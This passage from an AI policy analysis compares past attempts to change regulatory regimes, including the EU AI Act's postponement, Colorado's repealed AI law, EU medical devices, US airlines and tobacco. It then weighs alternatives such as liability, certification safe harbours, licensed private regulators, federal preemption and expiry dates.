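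AI policy can also become hard to change without a dedicated AI regime. Ramzanali and Lenhart use the term "regulatory debt" for what builds up when a government governs a new technology with laws written for other purposes. They compare it to software in which programmers keep adding features to badly written code until every addition is slow and expensive. They want Congress to create an expert agency, and their comparison is an argument rather than a measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that delay is harmless.

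In the EU, the technical detail may be the slowest part of the regime to change. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, took about eight months from proposal to law. EN 18286, the first of the AI standards, took more than three years from the Commission's original request to its citation in the Official Journal. Legislators left the detail to standards partly so that it could keep up with technology. If JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards, produces a poor test for bias, legislators may be able to amend the law to work around the test years before the committee replaces it.

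## What happened when governments tried to change such regimes?

The EU has already amended the AI Act once because JTC 21, the committee that writes the Act's standards, was late. Colorado has repealed its AI law. These are the clearest tests so far of whether governments can change course on AI, but both changes came before the rules had started to apply. Older regimes show what happens after firms and officials have lived with the rules for years. The closest precedent is the EU's law on medical devices, which uses the same method as the AI Act and also relies on notified bodies. American airline regulation kept new competitors out for forty years, and the largest American cigarette maker asked for the regime that now governs it.

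### The AI Act's late start

Pressure for a delay began more than a year before the high-risk rules were due in August 2026. Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A month later, the heads of more than forty European companies signed a letter asking for a two-year pause, to give companies time to implement the rules and the EU time for "further simplification", according to Kroet (2025), *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. The Commission refused at first.

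By November the Commission had changed its mind, and on the 19th it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. A timeline from Parliament's research service dates the law's adoption to 29 May, but the text in the Official Journal lists Parliament's vote on 16 June, the governments' decision on 29 June, signature on 8 July and publication on 24 July. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun.

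The process took eight months from proposal to publication. The AI Act had taken 39 months, and EU laws in the previous parliamentary term took about 20 on average, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry's European association.

Legislators wrote in the preamble that delays to standards, guidance and national authorities would raise compliance costs too much to justify keeping the original date. A comparison within the Act suggests that this reason was more than a pretext, although companies had other reasons to want a delay. The chief executives had asked for a pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The general-purpose rules also lacked harmonised standards, but they started on time in August 2025 because developers could follow a code of practice instead. Makers of high-risk systems had no such substitute,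 and legislators postponed their rules.

The comparison is imperfect because the general-purpose rules were only a month away when the executives wrote, they affected far fewer companies, and the Commission could not fine anyone under them for another year. Still, lobbying alone failed in July 2025, and lobbying succeeded once it was clear that the standards would not be ready in time.

In a presentation, the standards bodies told government officials that they were late because the work was the first of its kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard (Council of the European Union, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). Nobody has shown that companies slowed the drafting on purpose. CEN and CENELEC later decided to publish standards first and correct them afterwards. Under their fast track, comments from the public enquiry go into the next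 version of a standard, and JTC 21 starts work on that version as soon as the current one is published, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

The rest of the package had causes other than late standards. Legislators also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into the EU's machinery law, to avoid overlapping requirements. *EU AI Act implementation*, from the AI research project ALFIE, reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought too much regulation was holding back industrial AI, and that large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time. A March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service also traces the package to the Draghi report on European competitiveness, which warned that accumulating regulation raises compliance costs and creates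 barriers to entry. Barriers to entry, one part of the entrenchment argument, had therefore become a reason to loosen the rules.

The briefing adds that the Commission had originally estimated a company's maximum compliance cost at €10,000 and now accepted that several of its estimates might be too low. The Commission expected the later start to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year. It did no separate impact assessment of the changes because it considered them technical.

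Critics who wanted strong rules rejected that description. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups, objected that powerful companies could now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to fight it. The groups also pointed out that the delay rewards providers who launch before the deadline. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC saw room for further deregulation.

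Critics who thought the Act too burdensome were not satisfied either. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the delay but asked for it in a separate law, fearing that legislators rushing to meet the August deadline would accept weak reforms and leave design flaws in place for years. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) judged the changes more cosmetic than real and concluded that the EU had only gained time.

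Consumer groups, trade unions and other campaigners were the main defenders of the old rules, and they partly succeeded. The Commission had proposed that companies should no longer have to register a system in the public database if they decide it is not high-risk. Legislators kept the requirement but reduced the information companies must publish. Large companies mostly asked for relief from the rules, although the entrenchment argument implies that they would defend them.

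The same law bans AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images. The governments added the ban in March 2026, after a public outcry in January over images that users had made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's x.AI. The ban has applied since 2 December.

### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered AI used for important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from the use of AI. A company that completed the listed steps, such as impact assessments, was legally presumed to have taken that care. The law thus resembled the AI Act, but it did not require a conformity assessment before a sale.

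Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. Lawmakers tried to amend the law in 2025, failed to agree, and delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The Trump administration issued an executive order against state AI laws, and x.AI challenged the Colorado law in federal court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general then promised not to enforce it that summer.

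Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026, so the original never took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and it also drops the impact assessments. Companies will still have to tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them, keep documentation and respect certain consumer rights. The law is due to start on 1 January 2027, unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

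Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists federal pressure and the EU's May 2026 agreement among the developments that led Colorado to set up the committee behind the new law. The EU agreement came too late to have prompted the committee, which had already reported when the agreement was reached a week before Polis signed the law. The Commission's November 2025 proposal could have had some influence, and the federal pressure certainly came early enough.

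Negotiations over the old law lasted several years, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Consumer advocates defended the law, while technology companies warned that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado. Hardly anyone earned a living from the law yet, because no company had ever had to comply with it.

### Medical devices in Europe

European directives of the 1990s required medical devices to go through much the same steps that the AI Act sets for AI, and notified bodies checked the riskier devices.

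Poly Implant Prothèse, the French company behind the breast-implant fraud, sold its implants under these directives. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, announced its visits in advance, and the manufacturer's staff hid the cheap industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French inspectors found it in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the old law had not required notified bodies to make surprise visits or test the devices themselves unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

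The Commission had consulted on an overhaul of device law in 2008, so the scandal sped up a reform that some officials already wanted. Some tightening came fairly soon under the existing directives. In September 2013 the Commission set stricter rules for approving notified bodies and recommended surprise audits. The full reform took much longer. The Commission proposed it in September 2012, and legislators adopted it in April 2017, seven years after the fraud was discovered.

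Dagmar Roth-Behrendt, who led the work on the bill in the European Parliament, wanted a central agency to approve the riskiest devices, as already happens with many medicines. Manufacturers campaigned against the idea, arguing that it would keep new devices from patients without making them safer. Legislators kept notified bodies despite the implant fraud, and settled for expert panels that review the assessments of some high-risk devices.

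The stricter regime soon ran short of assessors. Every notified body had to apply for approval again, and their number fell from about 80 at the time of the scandal to 36 by early 2023. Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices they had sold for years. By October 2022 they had filed about 8,000 applications and received about 2,000 certificates.

Legislators responded by extending the deadlines. In April 2020 they took three weeks to postpone the start of the new rules by a year because of the pandemic. In early 2023, when hospitals risked losing devices they relied on, they took about ten weeks to extend most of the old certificates to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. Manufacturers had to apply for new certificates by May 2024 to qualify. Some devices may therefore stay on sale until 2028 based on checks that legislators judged too weak in 2017. Companies with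 new devices have needed certificates under the stricter rules since May 2021, which gives incumbents the same kind of advantage as the AI Act's grandfathering.

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the 2017 law. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead review devices periodically. The package would also move medical devices out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules, as legislators later did with machinery. DIGITALEUROPE credits that idea to sustained industry advocacy. A European doctors' association warned that such changes could leave the Act's safeguards without effect for medical AI.

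### American airlines

From 1938 the United States controlled entry into the airline business much more tightly than any compliance regime does. Besides showing that it could fly safely, a new airline had to persuade the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency in charge, that the public needed its service. The sixteen airlines already flying in 1938 received their routes under a grandfather clause. By the mid-1970s mergers had reduced them to ten, and the board had admitted no new major carriers, granting none of the 79 applications it received between 1950 and 1974. World Airways applied in 1967 to offer cheap coast-to-coast flights, and more than six years later the board dismissed the application because the file was out of date.

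The board also set fares, but it had no power over flights within a single state, so passengers could see how competition affected prices. In the mid-1970s Pacific Southwest Airlines charged under $19 for the 338 miles between Los Angeles and San Francisco, while a regulated flight of 399 miles from Boston to Washington cost about $42.

Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1975, when high inflation made a policy that promised lower prices attractive. Most of the large airlines and their unions fought deregulation, predicting ruinous competition, the loss of service to small towns and trouble financing new aircraft. United, the largest airline, changed sides because the board kept refusing it new routes. The board itself then stopped defending the system under Alfred Kahn, an economist whom President Carter made chairman in 1977. Kahn approved discounts and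 opened routes under the existing law, and Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The board closed at the end of 1984.

In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk examined how scattered consumers had prevailed over organised industries in airlines, trucking and telecommunications. In their account, economists had agreed for years that the regulation raised prices, and their case appealed to both liberals who wanted to help consumers and conservatives who wanted less government. Leaders of both parties competed to take up the cause. Once regulators began to open the airline market on their own, the airlines could no longer count on keeping the old system even if Congress did nothing.

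Many new airlines appeared after the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Most of them failed, and by the 2010s mergers had left four companies with roughly 80% of domestic traffic, so removing a barrier to entry did not prevent concentration. Deregulation also did not change safety rules, which a different agency handles and which are closer in purpose to AI rules.

### American tobacco

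The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it any. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, then negotiated with a leading health group, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and backed a bill giving the FDA that authority. Its smaller rivals opposed the bill and nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Congress passed the bill in June 2009 with large majorities.

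The law helped the market leader in ways its rivals had predicted. Limits on advertising make it harder for a small brand to win customers from a well-known one. Cigarettes on the market on 15 February 2007 could stay on sale without review. A newer product has to be substantially equivalent to an older one, or its maker has to convince the FDA that selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", counting its effects on people who might start smoking as well as on current smokers. This is a harder test than conformity assessment, because meeting a published list of requirements isn't enough.

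The burden became clear when the FDA extended these rules to e-cigarettes in 2016. Companies applied to sell millions of products, mostly variations in flavour and strength, and the agency rejected nearly all of them. By the end of 2024 it had authorised 34, all from brands that large tobacco companies owned by then. Many small makers kept selling without permission, so the rules did more to exclude entrants from the legal market than to stop them from selling.

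Public health groups accepted the deal because it gave the FDA power to set stricter standards for cigarettes later. The FDA tried to use that power to ban menthol cigarettes. Congress had banned other flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which accounts for over a third of American sales, and told the FDA to study it. An expert committee advised in 2011 that removing menthol would benefit public health, but the FDA did not propose a ban until 2022. Cigarette makers and shops opposed it, as did some civil rights leaders, who feared that police would use a ban against Black smokers, most of whom smoke menthols. Other civil rights groups supported it. The Biden administration put off the decision in an election year, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

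The 2009 law left states free to restrict sales, and Massachusetts and California banned the sale of menthol cigarettes. Industry opposition to a federal ban therefore did not stop some states from tightening their rules.

### The attempts compared

| Attempted change | Direction | Trigger | Time taken | Main defenders of the old rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk rules postponed | Looser for a time | Missing standards and authorities, worries about competitiveness | 8 months from proposal | Civil society and consumer groups | Law in July 2026 |
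| AI Act: ban on sexual images without consent | Tighter | Outcry over AI image tools | 4 months from the governments' position | None prominent | Applies since December 2026 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Looser and partly replaced | Cost worries, federal pressure, lawsuit | 2 years | Consumer and privacy advocates | Replaced before it started |
| EU medical devices: reform of 2017 | Tighter | Breast-implant fraud | 7 years from the discovery | Manufacturers, on central approval | Stricter law that kept notified bodies |
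| EU medical devices: longer life for old certificates | Looser for a time | Shortage of notified bodies | About 10 weeks from proposal | None prominent | Most old certificates valid until 2027 or 2028 |
| EU medical devices: simplification | Looser | Cost and delay under the 2017 law | Proposed in December 2025 | Some doctors, on AI safeguards | Pending when proposed |
| US airlines | Replaced by competition | High fares, inflation, Senate hearings | 40 years, or under 4 from the hearings | Most large airlines and unions | Deregulated in 1978 |
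| US tobacco law | Tighter | Failed attempt by the FDA, decades of health evidence | 13 years from the FDA's attempt | Smaller cigarette makers | Passed in 2009 |
| US menthol ban | Tighter | Health evidence | 14 years from the expert advice | Cigarette makers, shops, some civil rights leaders | Withdrawn in 2025 |

### Rival explanations

The entrenchment argument explains some of these results well. Airlines with guaranteed routes defended the system that guaranteed them, cigarette makers fought the menthol ban, and device manufacturers resisted central approval. The argument explains the AI cases poorly, because large companies in Brussels and Colorado wanted the rules postponed or cut, while consumer groups defended them.

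Timing could reconcile lock-in theory with the AI cases. The theory predicts resistance to change only after people have adapted to the rules, and these rules had not started, so companies had spent little on compliance and had little to protect. If this is right, the AI cases are almost no evidence of how hard change will be in 2032. But companies may simply dislike being regulated, and would still ask for relief after ten years under the rules. Both explanations fit what happened in 2026. If the EU proposed to abolish conformity assessment some years after the rules start, the reaction of certified firms would distinguish between them, since only lock-in predicts that those firms would object.

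Some changes had little to do with who stood to gain. The EU postponed its AI rules and extended its old device certificates because it had too few assessors or standards, and enforcing the law would have taken legitimate products off the market. Almost any government would hesitate to do that, whatever lobbyists wanted. But incumbents benefited from both delays, and companies that expect a delay have less reason to prepare, which makes another delay more likely. When the 2023 extension passed, more than 20,000 device certificates were still waiting for replacement, partly because assessors were scarce and partly because manufacturers had put off applying.

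The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman suggested in 1989 that regulation tends to end when the regulated industry no longer gains much from it. Airlines that could not compete on price had competed by offering frequent flights, and by the early 1970s their planes were flying about half empty. The profits that regulation protected had largely gone into running those flights. On this view, the incumbents lost the fight over deregulation in 1978 partly because they had less to defend than it seemed. Derthick and Quirk give more weight to ideas and political leadership. The airlines' vigorous opposition is evidence against Peltzman's explanation, although United's switch to supporting deregulation fits it.

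An old arrangement may also survive because it is better than the proposed alternative. The survival of notified bodies after the implant fraud looks like lock-in only if the benefits of central approval would have outweighed its drawbacks, and the legislators who rejected it had reasons. The United States, where devices need the FDA's permission, has also had scandals, including one over metal hip implants that reached the market through a shortcut for products similar to older ones. The menthol case is easier to judge because the government's expert advisers had concluded that a ban would improve public health.

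### Was loosening easier than tightening?

In the European cases, legislators postponed rules within weeks or months but took years to write stricter ones. The American cases are more mixed, because abolishing the airline regime took forty years and Congress tightened tobacco law with the market leader's help.

The consequences of inaction explain these speeds better than whether a change loosened or tightened the rules. In 2023 inaction would have removed devices from hospitals, and in August 2026 it would have brought into force rules that companies had no agreed way to follow. These deadlines forced even opponents of looser rules to negotiate. Inaction on menthol left the cigarettes on sale, so a president could avoid a difficult choice by waiting. Inaction also favored the airlines until Kahn began to change the rules from inside the board. Postponing rules is easy because a deadline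 is approaching, but loosening a regime already in operation, with no such deadline, could be as slow as tightening it.

The ban on sexual images shows that a deadline can also help those who want stricter rules. It became law within four months after the governments proposed it, as part of a package that had to pass by August. EDRi's groups supported action on the harm but complained that legislators had rushed the text through the wrong procedure.

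Governments sometimes tightened rules without a disaster. Two of the successful cases did follow scandals, the implant fraud and the outcry over Grok. The tobacco law followed no single event, though cigarettes had been killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, and the largest company in the market supported it. The menthol ban, which had neither a recent scandal nor a large company behind it, failed. Older US drug laws also followed disasters. Congress required safety testing of new drugs in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and proof that drugs work in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad.

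A handful of cases cannot establish such a rule, but the pattern is worrying for AI, where a disaster could be large. After a disaster, governments also tend to fix the part of the system that failed without rethinking the rest. After the implant fraud, legislators made notified bodies stricter, but manufacturers still chose and paid their own assessors.

### What famous cases leave out

These cases are well known because their outcomes were dramatic, so they give a distorted picture of how often reform succeeds. Airline deregulation is famous because the incumbents lost, and anyone who drew only on cases like it would think that concentrated interests usually give way. Health campaigners know the effort to ban menthol cigarettes because it failed, and a collection of such failures would make change look almost impossible. Any list of attempts also leaves out the reforms that nobody proposed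 because officials expected to lose, so it makes regimes seem easier to change than they are.

Quiet revisions are also missing, and they may be the most common kind. Under the method that the AI Act copies, the EU adopted a machinery law in 1989 and replaced it with substantially new ones in 2006 and 2023. It adopted a toy safety law in 1988 and replaced it in 2009 and 2025. The 2025 version restricts a wider range of harmful chemicals, including some that interfere with hormones, and no single scandal produced it. The EU tightened these regimes without a disaster, even though they had well-established manufacturers and assessors.

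A fairer test would take every EU product law since 1985 and record each attempt to change it, including the direction, the time taken and who objected. Researchers could then see whether laws with more certified firms or busier notified bodies changed less often. The two laws above had full revisions 16 to 21 years apart, with smaller amendments in between, and such a study might find similar gaps for other laws. That may be often enough for toys, but an AI law on the same schedule would get its first full revision after 2040.

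## Which arrangements would leave governments freer to change course?

Instead of a compliance regime, a government could wait to pass AI rules until it knows more, rely on lawsuits, license private certifiers, or stop lower levels of government from making their own rules. It could also keep a compliance regime and build in ways to revise it. Each choice affects new developers, the industry's influence, public pressure, and how hard it is to change policy later.

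### Waiting until the effects are clear

A government that has no AI-specific rules can change course without having to undo any. Entrants pay no AI-specific compliance costs, and incumbents have no standards committee to dominate. General laws on fraud, discrimination and dangerous products still apply.

David Collingridge described the drawback of waiting, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) expect the same problem with AI. Governments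 may understand a new capability only once it is entrenched, when they can do little about who controls the market.

American chemicals policy shows how waiting to regulate can make regulation harder. When Congress passed its first general law on industrial chemicals in 1976, about 62,000 were already in use, and it let them stay on the market without testing. Over the next four decades, the Environmental Protection Agency required tests on only about 200 of them and restricted five. This was partly because the law placed a heavy burden of proof on the agency, but the agency also started with a huge backlog.

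The same could happen with hiring software. If employers spend ten years building their recruitment around CV rankers that keep no logs, a later government that wants logs will have to make thousands of employers change systems. It will also have no records from those ten years to show whether the software did any harm.

Waiting does keep the public alert. In the November 2026 elections, voters in ten American states decided more than forty local measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Data centres annoy their neighbours in ways that biased CV-ranking software does not, so the same voters may care less about other AI rules.

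Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong. By that test, a light regime that is easy to amend can be a better first step than no regime, but he did not conclude that governments should always regulate early.

### What officials can do once a regime exists

A regime gives officials technical files to read, incident reports to compare and staff who can recognize a bad file. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers this the strongest reason to create a federal regime soon. He thinks serious AI rules may become necessary within a few years and that the government cannot build the expertise for them in days or months. Even if officials ran the regime badly at first, the legal powers would exist when politicians wanted to use them. As an example of acting without such powers, he cites the June 2026 export-control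 order against Anthropic, which officials improvised under a law not designed for AI.

The AI Act already lets authorities correct a mistake in the rules, one product at a time. Suppose Shortlist, the hypothetical CV ranker, meets every requirement in 2030, but an inspector finds that it marks down people with career breaks, most of whom are mothers, and that no standard tests for this. Under Article 82, a market surveillance authority can order the maker of a compliant high-risk system to remove a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights by a set deadline. The maker has to fix every copy on the EU market, and the European Commission then decides whether the order was justified. The maker can't use the presumption of conformity as a defence, because the authority already accepts that the product complies.

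Authorities can have a product withdrawn or recalled if it breaks the rules. The Commission has had similar powers over general-purpose models since August 2026.

These powers let officials act years before a committee rewrites a standard, but an order to one firm does not change the standard. A rival could sell a CV-ranking tool with the same fault until an inspector found that tool too.

The FRONTIER Act, the American bill on the most capable models, may gain stronger powers of this kind. Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, is revising it to let the government order specific corrections or pause a model. Officials could use these powers only if a developer had failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately, whereas Article 82 requires no such failure.

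### Leaving it to the courts

Courts can apply existing laws to AI without waiting for legislators to pass new ones. In 2023 Derek Mobley, who had been turned down for more than a hundred jobs, sued Workday, whose software many of the employers used to screen applicants. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a US federal judge let the age claim proceed under a 1967 law on behalf of other applicants over forty.

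Liability law favors new firms in some ways. They pay no fixed compliance cost before their first sale and can choose their own precautions, which helps if their product is unusual. Large companies have no technical standard to shape, though they can lobby for caps on damages. Judges can also require more care as knowledge improves, without reducing the value of any firm's certificate.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the trade-off between liability and regulation in 1984. Liability works well when firms know more than officials about the risks they create, and it saves money because courts act only after harm occurs. It works badly when firms cannot pay for the harm or victims are unlikely to sue. An applicant whom Shortlist wrongly rejects probably never learns of the error, so she is unlikely to sue Shortlist's maker.

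Developers' inability to pay for the damage they cause matters more at the frontier. Suppose a developer worth €1 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing €100 billion in damage. The expected damage is €100 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only €1 million, so liability alone gives it no reason to spend €2 million to remove the risk. Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the same conduct had also risked a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Developers would then pay for some of the risk before the disaster, but judges would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been.

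Lawsuits can also inform the public, though sometimes late. Suits by American states in the 1990s forced cigarette makers to release millions of pages of internal documents, but by then people had been smoking for generations.

Europe is about to combine liability with its compliance regime. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will cover software. Courts will presume a product defective if it fails to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred, so the AI Act's requirements will help some claimants. The new rules cover death, injury and damage to property or data, so a rejected applicant would still have to rely on discrimination law. The Commission proposed a separate law to make claims over AI easier but dropped it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

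### Certificates that protect against lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that volunteer. In return, certified developers would get a safe harbour protecting them from tort claims (civil claims for damages) when customers misuse their models. Several certifiers would compete, each with its own standards and ways of checking.

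Ball thinks the transition to advanced AI needs different rules from the period after it, and that nobody can yet predict what the later rules should be. He therefore prefers a process that can try several approaches. He would also regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly.

A safe harbour would make it easier to tighten certification moderately, but it would give firms a reason to resist repeal. Suppose the protection is worth €30 million a year to a developer. Certifiers could raise the yearly cost of certification by almost that much before the developer did better by leaving. Because the scheme is voluntary, a larger increase would drive the developer out. If the government wanted to end the protection, the developer would have reason to spend up to €30 million a year to keep it.

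American history supports the worry that legal protection for a new industry, even when meant to be temporary, can last for decades. In 1957 Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies for ten years because they could not buy enough insurance. It has kept renewing the limit, most recently in 2024, when it extended it to 2065. A 1996 law protects internet platforms from most suits over what their users post. Donald Trump and Joe Biden both called for its repeal, but Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in 2018. Both laws have defenders who think they serve the public, so their survival doesn't prove that they are mistakes.

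According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version of the bill could have protected certified developers in civil suits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 orders a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). A software trade association objected that California was setting up its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

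### Private regulators that compete

A more demanding proposal, known as regulatory markets, would require each AI company to hire a private regulator. Government would license these regulators and set the outcomes that companies must achieve. Competition among regulators is supposed to produce better methods of checking, but it could equally make them lenient, since companies choose their own.

Bova and colleagues modelled how government could pay the regulators to prevent this. In their model, a careful regulator spends money on good tools and catches some unsafe companies, while a careless one catches none. Companies know which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to take shortcuts. The companies of interest are those that behave safely only under a careful regulator.

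Suppose careful checking costs a regulator 1 unit per company and the government pays up to 1.5. These figures are an illustration, and they assume that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something:

| How the government pays | Careful regulator, company behaves safely | Careless regulator, company takes shortcuts | Which earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to every regulator | 0.5 | 1.5 | Careless |
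| 1.5 only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 | Careless |
| 1.5 unless the regulator missed unsafe behaviour | 0.5 | 0 | Careful |

Paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior backfires, because a regulator that scares companies into behaving safely earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they fail to detect something they should have detected. They also warn that paying too much leads to needless checks where risks are low.

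In the simulations, regulatory markets balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation did, but no country has tried them for AI. The recommended payment also depends on the government being able to spot what a private regulator missed, so the government needs testing skills of its own. That makes regulatory markets much less appealing to a government that wants private regulators because it lacks experts.

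Such a market would probably be easier to adjust than a single standard, because officials could change the target or revoke one licence and keep the others. But the licensed regulators would be an organised group with a reason to resist any replacement. If only two or three served the largest developers, revoking a licence could leave some developers without a regulator, much as Europe's shortage of notified bodies made its medical device law hard to enforce.

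### A three-year freeze on state laws

In the United States, much of the debate over later policy change concerns preemption, in which federal law bars states from making or enforcing their own rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a similar ban to a defence bill also failed.

The third attempt, the Great American AI Act, offered something in return. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and given large frontier developers much the same duties as the later FRONTIER Act. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the federal AI testing centre, which received $15 million at the time, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from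 the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI and their general laws on matters such as civil rights and privacy, and their attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules.

The sponsors said the three-year limit guaranteed that Congress would return to the subject. They also argued that preemption would relieve small developers. California's law on disclosing training data, for example, applies to developers of every size, while the draft concentrated disclosure requirements on the largest ones. Preemption would help entrants, who can least afford to follow several sets of state rules.

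Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Bullock called the draft's safety provisions the best anyone in Congress had offered, but thought its preemption of state law made it harmful overall. He argued that courts would look at what a state law does and ignore its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, the draft could have suspended a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

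Bullock worried most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so blocking state laws might lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" framework from 2026 indefinitely. An earlier freeze suggests that a three-year limit would have offered little protection. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. That ban was popular because it kept bills down, though, and a renewed freeze on AI safety laws would have had more vocal opponents.

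The sponsors revised the draft in seven weeks and introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act in July. *What They're Saying*, a press release from Trahan's office, describes the preemption as narrower. However, the preemption no longer had an expiry date, so states would lose less power than under the draft, but the loss would be permanent. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that state laws would lapse at once, while the federal system of private assessors would take years to set up. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute that supported the bill, wanted state laws to stay until their federal replacements were ready. This condition would prevent the gap with little added burden on developers.

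The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes first. Democrats have won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan plans to bring forward her revised version. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any AI law will still have to survive a presidential veto.

The alternatives compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Entrants | Industry influence | Public pressure | Later change |
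|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI rules | No compliance cost, but incumbents' lead in the market grows | Little to shape, except the decision to wait | Stays high after visible harm | Easy on paper, harder as the technology spreads |
| Compliance regime | Fixed cost before the first sale | Strong in standards committees | May fall once products carry a mark | Officials can correct single products, but the method itself is hard to replace |
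| Liability | No cost before sale, but uncertain damages | Mainly lobbying for caps and exemptions | Lawsuits reveal facts, often late | Gradual, through court decisions |
| Certificate with a safe harbour | Helps firms that can afford certification | Strong if firms choose their certifier | May fall, with fewer lawsuits to reveal problems | Moderate tightening is easy, ending the protection is hard |
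| Licensed private regulators | Another supplier to pay, unless the state pays | Depends on who pays the regulators | Untested | Targets are easy to change, the market is hard to abolish |
| Federal preemption | One set of rules instead of many | Concentrated in Washington | Loses its easiest outlet, the states | Depends on Congress |

### Expiry dates

Inaction usually keeps a law in force, but when a law has an expiry date, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. The Great American AI Act would have applied this to preemption by limiting it to three years. The EU AI Act's reviews are much weaker. The 2024 text requires the Commission to report on the whole Act every four years from 2029, but nothing lapses if legislators ignore the report. Even the Commission's five-year power to change the list of sensitive uses renews automatically unless Parliament or the member governments object.

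Expiry dates have ended some privileges that incumbents wanted to keep. In 1995 the EU exempted container shipping lines from part of its ban on cartels so that they could run joint services, and it renewed the exemption several times. The shipping lines wanted another renewal, but their customers complained, and the Commission let the exemption lapse in April 2024. The American limit on nuclear liability also had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it whenever a lapse would have mattered. The shipping lines' customers were organised and were paying for the service, while hardly anyone expects to be the victim of a nuclear accident.

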